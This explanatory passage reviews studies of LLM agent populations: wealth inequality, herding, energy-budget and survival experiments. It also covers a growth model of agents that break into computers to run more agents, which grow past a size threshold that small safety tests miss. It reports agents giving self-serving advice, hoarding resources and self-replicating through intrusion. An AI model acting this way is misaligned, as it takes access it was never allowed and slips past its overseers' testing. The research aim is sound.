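Inequality also appears in a deployed economy of agents. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of about 0.58 across 22 participants in October 2026. Taxes and refunds make the measure used for this figure more equal. The Gini coefficient for the number of items each participant had created was 0.745. These are snapshots over three days, and they do not show whether differences in motive, ability or activity caused the inequality.

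Agents' choices, as well as their holdings, can become concentrated. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents choose among 48 songs. The Gini coefficient for the songs' popularity, averaged across 13 language models, is 0.45 when agents choose independently, 0.71 under weak social influence and 0.79 under strong influence. If each song belonged to a different seller, the buyers' behavior would lead to a few sellers earning most of the income.

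More capable agents do not always accumulate more resources. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave five agents an energy budget that they use up by generating text and refill by answering questions correctly. The larger models used more energy than they gained, even when they needed no more energy per word than the smaller ones. When told to maximize their own energy, agents rarely sabotaged one another, although some gave others self-serving advice.

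In an older experiment, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested whether agents gather resources without being told to. They placed up to 60 agents on a grid with patches of energy and gave them no goal. Once the agents had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled in the rich patches, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Neither result cleanly measures greed, because an agent can gather energy while staying put and can explore without taking anything.

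In a version without fighting or sharing, agents with identical instructions also built up different energy reserves. Most reproduced as soon as they had the required 150 units, but some saved much more first. Even copies of one model can therefore differ in bias, though it is unclear whether these differences last.

### A threshold for growth

A population of agents could also use resources to add more agents. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that break into computers and use them to run further agents. If N agents work together and succeed with probability p(N), their number changes according to

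$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt}=N\left[\kappa\,p(N)-\mu\right],\qquad p(N)=1-(1-p_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here τ is the length of an attempt, κ is the number of agents added per existing agent after a success, and μ is the fraction lost during each attempt. The success rate p₀ comes from a test with N₀ agents, and β measures how much additional agents help. The population shrinks if p(N) is below μ/κ and grows if it is above.

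In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time but need a 20 per cent success rate for their population to grow. With β = 0.035, the population starts to grow once it has more than 463 members, which a safety test with 16 agents would not detect.

The model predicts this threshold, but nobody has measured one. Crawley and Tanaka cite evidence that success rates rise with the number of agents, including tests with up to 1,024 agents on software tasks, but the published data they cite for cybersecurity stop at 16 agents. The threshold is also very sensitive to β, and would be about 170 agents at β = 0.05 and 5,800 at β = 0.02. If each success added 5 per cent more agents, perhaps because the agents were slightly more likely to expand, the threshold would fall from 463 to about 330.

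The result also depends on each success adding agents in proportion to the existing population. If each success added a fixed number instead, the population would level off. The model tracks only the total resources held by AI agents as a class, not how those resources are divided among them.

### What groups of 7 to 60 can test

The mean-field premise that no single agent matters does not hold in a group of seven, where each agent makes up 14 per cent of the population. A group of 60 comes closer to meeting it, since each agent makes up less than 2 per cent. But 60 agents are still too few to measure the upper tail of a wealth distribution, because the richest 1 per cent would be less than one agent.

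The Gini coefficient of 0.58 for the deployed economy with 22 participants has a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0.41 to 0.72. If holdings followed a Pareto distribution, the richest 1 per cent of a large population would hold about 15 per cent of the total at a Gini coefficient of 0.41 and about 47 per cent at 0.72.

Some effects in small groups would disappear in larger ones. In the server experiment, nine agents choosing servers at random with the best probabilities would finish an average of 7.4 jobs out of a possible 8. With 900 agents and a hundred times the capacity, they would fill nearly all 800 places, because random variation would be small relative to the size of the group. If all 900 chose server A, however, they would still waste a quarter of the capacity. Losses from identical reasoning therefore persist in large populations more than losses from bad luck do.

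Other effects appear only in larger groups. A test with 24 agents could miss a collective bias that becomes certain at 10,000, and a test with four could make cooperation look stable even though it collapses at 64.

Small experiments are more useful for measuring how one agent responds to a given population. Ezaki and colleagues measured this by writing the earlier rounds themselves, so that every agent faced the same situation. Flint and colleagues did so by recording a model's choices after every possible history. An experimenter could likewise tell an agent how much the others hold on average, vary that number, and record how much the agent takes with and without a slight acquisitive bias. Those measurements would provide the response curve needed for a mean-field calculation of what a very large population would do.
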